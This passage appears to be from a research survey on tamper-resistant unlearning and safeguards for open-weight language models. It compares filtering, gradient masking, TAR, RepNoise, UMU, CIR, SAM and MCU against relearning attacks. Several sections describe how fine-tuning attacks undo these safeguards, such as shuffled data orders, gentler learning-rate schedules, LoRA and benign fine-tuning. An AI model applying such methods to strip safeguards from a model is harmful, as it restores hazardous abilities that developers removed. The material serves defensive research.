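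Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues attacked 1.7-billion-parameter models that Pratyush Maini and others had pretrained with and without toxic and harmful text. The filtered models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and they were more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt included examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. This is plausible, but Maini's models differ from O'Brien's own in size, training data and fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the reason.

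The lead author has since become more pessimistic about filtering. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of it. The team argued in 2025 that a model able to search for hazardous information would help an attacker little, because the attacker could run the same search. O'Brien now thinks this argument relied too much on the chatbots of the time, and that AI agents can help even skilled people a great deal. O'Brien also worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution, and gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot says it filtered the training data to limit the model's hacking ability, but O'Brien thinks the results on its private tests look weak.

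The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available but recommends combining it with others. Besides the problem of supplied information, it notes that researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities. A developer filtering for something less well mapped than the topics in WMDP would have to guess what to remove.

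### Other filters and model sizes

Several studies from 2026 examine whether filtering works differently at other scales, although none uses a larger language model than *Deep Ignorance* does. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful texts. In models of up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering resisted relearning better than RMU, and its advantage grew with model size.

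*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect increased with model size, from 35 million to 3 billion weights. This is encouraging because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would soon be useless, but the trend may not hold for today's leading open models, which are far larger.

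O'Brien and colleagues tried to make a model even harder to teach than an oracle by mixing false biology into the annealing text of a filtered model. They expected a model with wrong beliefs to learn the truth more slowly. It did learn slightly more slowly by the multiple-choice measure, but otherwise the false documents either made no difference or raised the forget score. The researchers suspect that the documents made the model more attuned to biology, which helped it guess.

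Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with gradient ascent in *DETER*. They alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with updates that made the model worse at medical text. They measured how much fine-tuning on PubMed, a database of medical papers, each model needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion weights, their model needed over 20 times as many tokens as one trained with filtering alone. The method also makes the model somewhat worse at text it is meant to handle well, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

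A model can therefore be more tamper-resistant than an oracle, relearning more slowly than the oracle does. This helps publishers of open weights, but it makes removal harder to measure, because slower relearning can have causes unrelated to how much the model knows.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

The model learns as usual from any hazardous document that the filter misses. Knowledge localisation instead keeps the hazardous text and controls where the model stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general method that multiplies the gradients from each training example by an example-dependent mask, so a developer can choose which parts of the network learn from which text.

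Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve a small set of weights for the unwanted subject, and the rule for each text depends on its label:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the other weights learn to work without them.
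- Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise in the subject, unlabelled text on it mostly updates them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 64-million-weight model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted language. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

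They then trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To test tamper resistance, they fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
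|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model recovered about seven times as fast as the filtered models, so filtering's advantage over circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't seem to be specific to that method. The strict filter removed three neighbouring fields that the weak filter kept, yet the strictly filtered model needed only 25 more steps. At least in this small test, losing related background knowledge made little difference to how fast a model learned the subject.

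The SGTM model had trained on all the biology articles, yet it took as long to relearn the subject as a model that had seen none of them. Removing knowledge after training therefore seems possible if the developer prepares for it from the start. That doesn't help with models that have already finished pretraining, which are the ones most unlearning methods address.

The four models don't have matching clean scores. SGTM began the attack with a higher loss on biology than either filtered model and was slightly worse at general text. To check whether this general weakness could explain its resistance, Shilov and colleagues attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM started with an advantage, but later in the attack its curve merged with the weak filter's. So it is safer to say that SGTM is about as resistant as filtering than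 that it is more resistant.

SGTM also needs about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia tokens. Hazardous material probably makes up a smaller share of a real corpus, and a rarer subject might be harder to confine. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because the models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. They expect that an SGTM model, like a filtered one, could use hazardous information from its prompt.

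## Training a safeguard against simulated fine-tuning attacks

Filtering and SGTM both need a new pretraining run. A developer who already has a finished model could instead fine-tune a copy on the unwanted subject to simulate a relearning attack, measure how much knowledge returns, and adjust the original so that less returns next time. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a method, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR's loss depends on how the model would behave after further training, whereas standard unlearning losses depend only on its behavior with its current weights.

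The method assumes an attacker who has the weights but can fine-tune them for only a limited number of steps, such as 500. Someone who could afford a large fraction of the cost of pretraining could train an unprotected model instead.

### How TAR works

TAR begins with an ordinary unlearning step called Random Mapping. It works much like RMU, but it acts on every layer and gives each token in the vocabulary its own random direction. The model also trains as usual on retain text. This step brings the forget score close to chance, but fine-tuning easily undoes the unlearning.

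The second stage repeats the following loop 750 times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, using an attack drawn at random from a short list. For biology, the list has six attacks, which combine three choices of training text with two learning rates.
2. At several points along the way, measure how well the copy has resisted, using forget text that the simulated attack didn't train on.
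3. Update the original weights so that the attacked copy would have resisted better, and so that the original still performs well on retain text.
4. Discard the copy and start again.

The objective is to choose weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) denotes the weights after a simulated attack, E is the average over attacks, and L_TR is low when the attacked model still fails on forget text. L_retain combines the ordinary prediction error on retain text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text. The two λ constants, which balance the losses, were 4 and 1 for biology. L_retain applies only to the model before the attack, so the objective does nothing to keep the attacked copy useful.

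An exact gradient would have to trace the effect of every original weight through 64 steps of training, which is far too expensive for a model with billions of weights. TAR uses a shortcut from meta-learning, a field that usually tries to find starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. The shortcut writes the attacked weights as θ′ = θ + d and treats d, the change the attack made, as a constant. The gradient is then just the gradient at the attacked weights:

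∇ L_TR(attack(θ)) ≈ ∇ L_TR(θ′)

Suppose an attack raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.62, and a value slightly below 0.62 would reduce the loss. TAR lowers the original 0.50 slightly, on the assumption that the next attack will again add about 0.12. The method therefore searches for starting weights from which a short training run gives poor results, whereas meta-learning usually searches for weights from which it gives good ones.

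The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An attacker tries to lower the model's cross-entropy, its error in predicting the next token, so one defence is to raise it. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error became very high in the first few steps of each simulated attack but soon fell again. This may be because a model can have a high cross-entropy by being confidently wrong, and a few updates can correct that.

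Maximizing entropy worked better. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this gives a cross-entropy of log(128,256), or about 11.76, on any text, and the attacker can't lower this error much without lowering the entropy too. With this loss, the error eventually stayed high through all 64 steps. In one much longer biology attack, the error never fell below 7 over 1,000 steps, whereas a model unlearned with LLMU, an older method that raises the error on forget text, recovered in under 20.

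### Results on WMDP

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately for each of WMDP's three subjects. The retain score is accuracy on MMLU, excluding the questions closest to the forgotten subject. The post-attack score is the mean over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other two subjects, with each attack repeated using three random seeds. Each attack lasted 500 steps, and the attacks differed in training text, learning rate, optimizer and other settings.

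| Subject | Method | Retain | Clean forget score | Mean post-attack score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | No defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% | – |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 91% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% | none |
| Biology | No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% | – |
| Biology | LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% | 77% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |
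| Cybersecurity | No defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% | – |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 75% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 22% |

In chemistry, RMU and TAR have clean forget scores within a point of each other. The attacks restored 18.5 of the 20.3 points RMU had lost, or 91%. TAR's score was 1.3 points lower after the attacks.

But TAR also lowered the retain score, by an average of 10.6 points over the three subjects, so the models in these comparisons match on forget scores but not on utility. A model that has lost 11 points on MMLU might be slower to learn anything, including chemistry.

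Tests of TAR's components offer a closer match. All of these figures are for biology:

| Model | Retain | Clean forget score | Mean post-attack score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% | 77% |
| Random Mapping alone | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 79% |
| TAR with λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% | 26% |
| TAR with λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |
| TAR without Random Mapping | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% | none |

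With λ_TR at 1, TAR's retain score (MMLU) is 3 points below LLMU's and their forget scores differ by 0.6 points, yet TAR's recovered share is a third of LLMU's. Random Mapping alone lowered MMLU more than this version of TAR did, and attacks still undid most of its unlearning. An adaptation of MLAC, an older meta-learned method, lowered MMLU to 49.1%, but attacks raised its biology score from 31.2% to 50.6%. So a low MMLU score doesn't make a model resistant, and most of TAR's resistance must come from the simulated attacks.

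Even so, that resistance is not evidence that TAR removes knowledge. Without Random Mapping, the model answered 47.3% of the biology questions correctly before the attacks, so it still had some of the knowledge, and fine-tuning it on biology lowered its score to 35.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that whenever TAR kept the forget score low, the attacked model had a low retain score too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. But some of the low post-attack scores therefore come from models that the attack had broken, and an attacker who could avoid breaking the model might recover much more of the knowledge.

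The model can tolerate some fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biology model on economics text at a low learning rate, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose by only 2 points.

### Known weaknesses and a second team's tests

Tamirisa and colleagues found several weaknesses in their own method, TAR. It was less robust to LoRA and to some learning rates outside the range of its simulated attacks. An early version also failed against an attack that trained on retain text and forget text in separate phases, which raised the biology score to 58.7%. When they added an attack of this kind to the simulations, that score fell to 29.7%, and the mean over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can therefore patch a weakness this way, but only after they have thought of the attack.

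Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the TAR biology model and a RepNoise model that their developers had released. RepNoise doesn't simulate attacks. It minimizes

L = L_retain − α · L_forget + β · L_noise

The first two terms of RepNoise's loss lower the prediction error on ordinary text and raise it on harmful answers. The third is the KL divergence of the model's activations on harmful text from random noise in every layer. The RepNoise paper reports that a Llama 2 chat model trained this way still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

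Qi and colleagues first reran the published attacks with almost no changes. The original RepNoise test always presented the training examples in the same order. When they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most successful run at each of two learning rates made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. They also reran three of the published 1,000-step attacks on TAR, using five random seeds for each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45% on WMDP biology. In the reruns, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, a recovered share of at least 75%.

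Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a software fault. Their program ignored the random seeds they chose, so the test attacks used data orders already used in TAR's training. After they corrected this, TAR still resisted consistently for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps the result depended on the order of the data. The WMDP results above come from the corrected version. In the first version of the paper, they claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps; in the current one, they claim hundreds.

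Other small changes helped the attacker. Both defences held up less well when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used public library. For TAR, a different learning-rate schedule turned an attack that sometimes failed into one that consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. Qi and colleagues found the likely reason in the training curves. The first few updates to a TAR model produce extremely large gradients, which seem to change the weights so much that the model stops working. A schedule that starts with a lower learning rate mostly avoids this. TAR's resistance may therefore depend heavily on unstable training, which would also explain why attacked TAR models lost so much general ability.

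Both models also regained abilities from text that shouldn't have taught them anything harmful. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model again answered many harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its WMDP biology score after fine-tuning on its own retain set. That set came from texts chosen for their relevance to biology, so it may have contained a little useful background. But TAR's training had already used it as material to keep, and it is unlikely to have taught the model most of what WMDP tests. Suppression of existing abilities therefore explains both results better than new learning does.

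The clean scores were also less reliable than they looked. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP biology with the standard prompt, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and read the answers from the model's full replies. Tamirisa and colleagues had discovered that their retain set contained a lot of forget-set material. A second model trained on cleaner data didn't show this jump in score, but it often gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

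MMLU also greatly understated the damage to the second model. Its MMLU score fell from 65.7% to 55.0%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests, perhaps because TAR had weakened its earlier refusal training. The comparison between LLMU and the lighter version of TAR relies on MMLU alone, so these results make it less reliable. Two models 3 points apart on MMLU could differ much more in their ability to do mathematics or write code.

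### Narrow claims about attackers

Qi and colleagues advise developers to state exactly which attacks a safeguard is meant to withstand, then test it thoroughly against them. They compare this to the rating of burglar-resistant safes. A buyer of a safe rated TL-15 knows that it can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes, but not whether it can withstand other tools or a longer attack.

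By this standard, the evidence supports only the claim that TAR resists many full fine-tuning attacks of up to 500 steps when they resemble the attacks simulated in its training. The safeguard fails if the attacker may use LoRA, however well it performs on average. A defence against accidental damage would need a weaker guarantee, since ordinary users don't search for a setting that breaks it. Qi and colleagues consider such defences worthwhile if developers describe them accurately.

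They also recommend designing attacks for the particular defence, as they did when they chose the gentler schedule after working out how TAR disrupted training. Their other recommendations include repeating attacks with several random seeds, using well-tested training software, checking a wide range of abilities, and fine-tuning on unrelated text before claiming that a model has unlearned anything.

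Later tests of TAR as a way to preserve refusals were no more encouraging. Hossain and colleagues found that the developers' refusal model reduced the worst-case compliance score by 0.12, but it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format. When they trained their own models, TAR lowered the average compliance score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but didn't lower it for two other models. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that TAR and a related safeguard were also vulnerable to attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

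### Meta-learning with less damage

Newer methods keep the simulated attack but try to avoid TAR's loss of utility. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model on forget text, as TAR does, and use it to calculate updates to the original. They change a weight only if the direction that would reduce the unwanted ability would also improve performance on retain text. TAR instead allows harmful side effects and relies on its retain loss to repair them. MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning updates so that they don't shrink as training goes on.

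Sondej and colleagues suggest why a simulated attack should help. Ordinary unlearning may switch off the parts of the network that hold the knowledge without changing them much. Inactive parts don't affect the output, so they receive no gradient and unlearning stops. Fine-tuning a copy on forget text switches them on again, so the next update can continue erasing them. If this is right, meta-learning could remove knowledge as well as make it harder to recover, but the experiments don't establish this. The researchers propose checking it with Deeb and Roger's test, which uses separate facts for the attack and the evaluation.

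Sondej and colleagues compared methods on WMDP biology and allowed each to lose at most 1 percentage point of MMLU accuracy, so the utility scores match much better than in the original TAR experiments. After relearning, MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%. Most of the advantage came from discarding the conflicting updates, although the simulated attack also helped. The comparison could have been more favourable to TAR, because they left out its initial unlearning step to isolate the meta-learning. The largest model had only about 1 billion weights, and the automated search chose each method's settings by how well it resisted the same kind of fine-tuning used to score it.

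Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU) comes closer to a full matched pair. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue that a model might resist relearning only because it has become bad at learning in general. TAR's retain loss wouldn't reveal this, because it measures only what the model can do before the attack, not what it can still learn.

UMU starts with a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning. The developer fine-tunes a copy on forget text and records the change in its weights, Δ. The developer then adds Δ to two models: the one being defended, with weights θ_d, and a frozen copy of the unlearned starting model, with weights θ_0. Training minimizes

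L_forget(θ_d + Δ) + λ · KL( frozen model at θ_0 + Δ ‖ defended model at θ_d + Δ )

The first term keeps the forgotten answers suppressed after the simulated attack. The second keeps the defended model's predictions on retain text close to those of a frozen model that has received the same change, Δ. If the frozen model didn't receive Δ, this term would penalize every effect of fine-tuning, including useful ones. Several versions of the defended model then go through a short trial on a new task, which helps the developer choose one to release.

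Li, Tao and colleagues tested UMU on Llama-3.2-3B with TOFU's smallest forget set, which has 40 question-and-answer pairs. The attack trained the model on 10% of these, about four pairs. The post-attack score is the highest score on the remaining pairs across all the learning rates and training lengths they tried. The forget and retain scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces. The last column shows accuracy after fine-tuning on a new task, sorting news stories by topic.

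| Method | Clean forget score | Retain | General utility | Post-attack score | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 14.0 | 93.7 | 91.7 | 88.0 | 79.7% |
| RMU + UMU | 13.7 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 52.3 | 84.0% |
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 89.4 | 92.9 | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Gradient difference + UMU | 18.5 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 25.0 | 85.2% |
| NPO | 18.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 18.2 | 83.5% |
| NPO + UMU | 17.7 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 15.1 | 86.1% |

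The two RMU models differ by less than half a point on each clean score, but by almost 36 points after the attack. If the original model did as well on the forget set as on the retain set, the recovered shares would be about 93% without UMU and 48% with it. The model with UMU also learned the new task better, so a general inability to learn can't explain its resistance.

A control experiment shows that this confusion is a real risk. Li, Tao and colleagues used gradient difference to train another version whose frozen reference model didn't receive Δ. Its post-attack score was 23.9, slightly better than UMU's 25.0, so it would have looked like the better safeguard if judged by relearning alone. But it reached only 78.9% on the new task, less than the undefended model.

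UMU still leaves much of the knowledge in place. After training on about four examples, the RMU + UMU model reproduced around half of the wording of answers outside those examples, which must have come largely from its weights. NPO alone resisted this attack much better than RMU + UMU, though it lowered the retain score by 6 points. The starting method therefore matters at least as much as the simulated attacks.

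The improvement also held for knowledge from pretraining. On FaithUn, a multiple-choice benchmark about real people, RMU had a clean forget score of 0% with and without UMU, and general utility differed by 0.4 points. The attack raised the forget score to 52.6% without UMU and 15.8% with it. Guessing would score above 0%, so both models may have suppressed the knowledge by learning to recognise the correct answer and avoid it. UMU's simulated attacks use only LoRA, and its developers tested it against full fine-tuning only on TOFU with the Llama model. All these results come from the developers' own tests, and TAR also initially appeared to resist thousands of fine-tuning steps in tests by its own developers.

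## Fine-tuning methods compared at the same forget accuracy

TAR and UMU make unlearning last by simulating attacks. Other methods control which parts of the model's activations or weights the unlearning changes. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, compared several of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They stopped each one when its forget score was close to chance (25%).

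The forget set consists of short sentences stating the answers to 203 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the attack trains on four fifths of the facts, and the forget score is measured on the remaining fifth. The attack makes 100 passes over its data, and the post-attack score is the highest point on the smoothed curve. Accuracy here means the average probability the model gives to the correct option.

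| Method | MMLU | Clean forget score | Post-attack score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 61.3% | 25.1% | 57.0% | 98% |
| NPO | 60.6% | 23.9% | 57.1% | 99% |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% |
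| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3% | 26.2% | 28.5% | 7% |

Gradient ascent here includes ordinary training on retain text, so it is gradient difference. All methods except one score within 4 points of chance before the attack, but their scores after it range from 28.5% to 57.1%. With MLP Breaking by itself, the score rises from 27.3% to 55.8%, almost the original score. With CIR and SAM added, it rises only from 26.2% to 28.5%.

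These two models differ in utility, but the more resistant one has the higher MMLU score, 65.3% against 61.8%, so damage to its general abilities can't explain its resistance. Damage was a possible explanation for TAR's resistance, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports that some unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B recovered little only because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

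### MLP Breaking and CIR

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, designed MLP Breaking to act on the outputs of the MLP blocks, where earlier research suggests that models store most of their factual knowledge. In Xiao and colleagues' version, the loss for each token of forget text is

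L = max(0, h · h₀ / ‖h₀‖²)

Here h is the block's current output and h₀ is its output in the original model. The loss starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the two vectors are at right angles. A second loss keeps the activations for retain text close to their original values.

Circuit breaking has a similar aim, but it minimizes the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A model can lower the cosine by adding a large vector in an unrelated direction, without losing anything. If h₀ is (1, 0) and h becomes (1, 10), the cosine falls from 1 to about 0.1, but the original component is still there and the MLP Breaking loss stays at 1.

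CIR changes the weight update instead of the loss. To show the problem it addresses, Sondej and Yang made a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France. The same update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. There are many ways to make "Paris" less likely, such as forgetting what a capital is, and most of them affect other facts too. Sondej and Yang argue that relearning works by repairing this general damage. An attacker's training text doesn't have to mention Paris if it restores the idea of a capital.

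For a single token, the update to a weight matrix is

ΔW = −η · g · aᵀ

where a is the activation entering the matrix, g is the gradient at its output, and η is the learning rate. Suppose a is (3, 1, 0) for the Paris fact and (3, 0, 1) for the Madrid fact, and the first number represents something they share. The update's effect on each fact is proportional to the dot product of that fact's activation with the one in the update. This is 10 for Paris and 9 for Madrid. If we first set the shared number in the update to zero, the products are 1 and 0. The update then has to be ten times as large to change Paris by the same amount, but it leaves Madrid alone.

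Real networks don't store shared features in separate numbers, so CIR has to find the shared directions statistically. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Sondej and Yang remove the average direction and 24 principal components from the activations, and the average and 36 components from the gradients. They recompute the components after every pass over the forget set. They assume that a direction common to many texts is irrelevant to any one fact, but acknowledge that this wouldn't work for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose relevant directions may be common too.

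CIR accounts for most of the improvement in their tests. With the best choice of layers for each method and no training on retain text, the cybersecurity score after the attack was 55.2% for circuit breaking. Adding CIR lowered it to 43.7%, and replacing circuit breaking with MLP Breaking lowered it further to 37.4%.

In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang noted the forget score when the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning and attacked the model. The attacks undid much of the later forgetting but didn't raise the score above the level they had noted. Sondej and Yang suggest that this explains Deeb and Roger's results, because those experiments allowed a 5% loss of utility. But they used variants of CIR on one model and one subject in all 50 runs. They also found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, so it needs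 testing on new runs.

Sondej and Yang's main comparison holds damage roughly constant instead of forget accuracy. They stopped CIR when its loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, gradient difference and circuit breaking lowered accuracy by at most 1 point, so they let the loss rise by 3% for those two methods. CIR still reduced the post-attack cybersecurity score 30 times as much as the better of the two. That ratio makes the difference sound larger than it is, because CIR's reduction can't be much more than 30 points, so the other method's must have been about 1 point. Still, CIR helps whether the methods are matched on damage or on forget accuracy.

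### SAM and MCU

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) addresses a different weakness. A model may fail on forget text at its exact current weights but succeed after a slight change to them. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use SAM to train against the worst small change:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ) ]

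L_forget is low when the model fails on forget text, δ is a change to the weights θ, and ρ limits its size. One gradient calculation gives an approximation of the worst δ, so SAM is much cheaper than TAR's simulated attacks. For small ρ, the maximum of L_forget is about

L_forget(θ) + ρ · ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖

so SAM penalizes steepness. With ρ at 0.01, two models with a forget loss of 1 and slopes of 0.5 and 50 would have SAM losses of 1.005 and 1.5. Training would favour the model in the flatter region.

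Fan and colleagues produced another near-matched pair by unlearning WMDP biology from Zephyr-7B using NPO with and without SAM. Both models had a clean forget score of 26%. Their MMLU scores were 42% with SAM and 44% without, around 15 points lower than before unlearning, so neither model would be very useful. After three passes over 20 forget examples, the forget score was 41% with SAM and 63% without. SAM's advantage shrank when the attacker had more data. After one pass over 60 examples, the score was 55% with SAM and 63% without.

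Xiao and colleagues' attack was much longer, and SAM alone did little against it. With SAM, gradient ascent and NPO both finished at 57.7% on cybersecurity, slightly above their scores without it. This is unsurprising, since SAM considers only small changes to the weights and a long attack can make large ones. SAM helped more in combination with CIR, lowering MLP Breaking's post-attack score on cybersecurity from 37.2% to 28.5%, but on biology adding SAM raised the score from 29.7% to 31.4%.

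Xiao and colleagues' own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes high-variance directions from the activations before calculating the loss. With MLP Breaking, the loss then compares only what remains of h and h₀, so the model can't reduce it by changing the directions that many texts share. CIR filters the update after the loss produces it, so a developer can use both MCU and CIR. MCU lowered MLP Breaking's post-attack cybersecurity score by about 4 points when used alone and by 5 to 6 points when added to CIR.

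They conclude that MCU is more reliable than SAM. MLP Breaking with CIR resisted relearning better with MCU than with SAM on biology and on Deeb and Roger's dates of twentieth-century events. But their best cybersecurity result came from SAM and appears only in the appendix. For MLP Breaking with SAM alone, the appendix's cybersecurity and event-date figures are identical in every column, which is almost certainly a copying error.

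### Why some changes are easy to reverse

Xiao and colleagues based MCU on an analysis of how activations move during unlearning and relearning. They ran PCA on the original model's activations for forget text and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variance. Unlearning moved the activations mainly along these directions. Relearning often undid more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along low-variance directions. They found the same pattern for every unlearning loss they tested.

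Their formula for the share of the change along one direction that relearning undoes is

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a positive constant. Suppose cT is 5. For a direction with a variance of 1, recovery is 1 − exp(−5), or about 99%. For a direction with a variance of 0.01, it is 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 5%. Ordinary unlearning puts most of its changes in directions of the first kind, which the attacker can reverse most cheaply.

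The derivation linearizes the network, treating changes in activations as proportional to changes in the weights. It also assumes that a training step on one text moves the activations for every other text in nearly the same way, which is exactly true only for infinitely wide networks, and that the attacker's text varies along the same directions as the forget text. Xiao and colleagues argue that the approximation is useful when training is short and gentle. Their attack lasts 100 passes, so the formula is more useful for explaining which changes recover first than for predicting how much will recover.

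The formula also implies that an attacker who trains for long enough eventually recovers everything. With cT at 500, recovery along the low-variance direction is 99% too. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that this may not happen, because low-variance directions tend to hold details specific to one text. Training on some facts therefore doesn't consistently push the model towards restoring the details of others. This is plausible for an attacker who lacks the target facts, but the argument doesn't cover one who has them.

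A similar argument could explain why CIR works. Along a direction where the relearning loss has curvature λ, T steps of gradient descent with learning rate η leave about exp(−ηλT) of the original change. Under some further approximations, λ is the product of two factors, one for how strongly the activations vary and one for the gradients. CIR filters both, so the changes that remain are in directions where relearning has little effect.

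A control experiment provides the best evidence that the choice of directions matters. Starting from MLP Breaking with CIR, Xiao and colleagues removed 32 directions from the loss in three ways. Removing the 32 with the most variance gave a post-attack cybersecurity score of 31.6%. Removing the next 32 gave 36.9%, and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%, about the same as removing none. MMLU scores differed by at most half a point.

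Xiao and colleagues also tried an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. After this attack, MLP Breaking with CIR scored 35.8% on cybersecurity without MCU and 28.7% with it. They describe the attack as strictly stronger than the usual one, but both scores are lower than those after the usual attack, so it isn't a harder test of either model on this subject.

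### Matching saved checkpoints

The clean scores in the main comparison match only roughly. MLP Breaking with CIR starts at 20.2% without MCU and 25.9% with it, so the model without MCU has more room to rise. To correct for this, Xiao and colleagues ran both methods up to the same WikiText loss and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after every pass over the forget set. They attacked each checkpoint separately, then compared two with nearly equal forget accuracy and similar WikiText loss.

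| Subject | MCU | Unlearning steps | WikiText loss, relative to original | Clean forget score | Post-attack score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | without | 96 | 1.0001 | 23.6% | 38.9% | 45% |
| Cybersecurity | with | 208 | 0.9991 | 23.9% | 32.6% | 26% |
| Biology | without | 154 | 1.0007 | 23.2% | 29.6% | 16% |
| Biology | with | 231 | 1.0005 | 22.8% | 25.4% | 6% |

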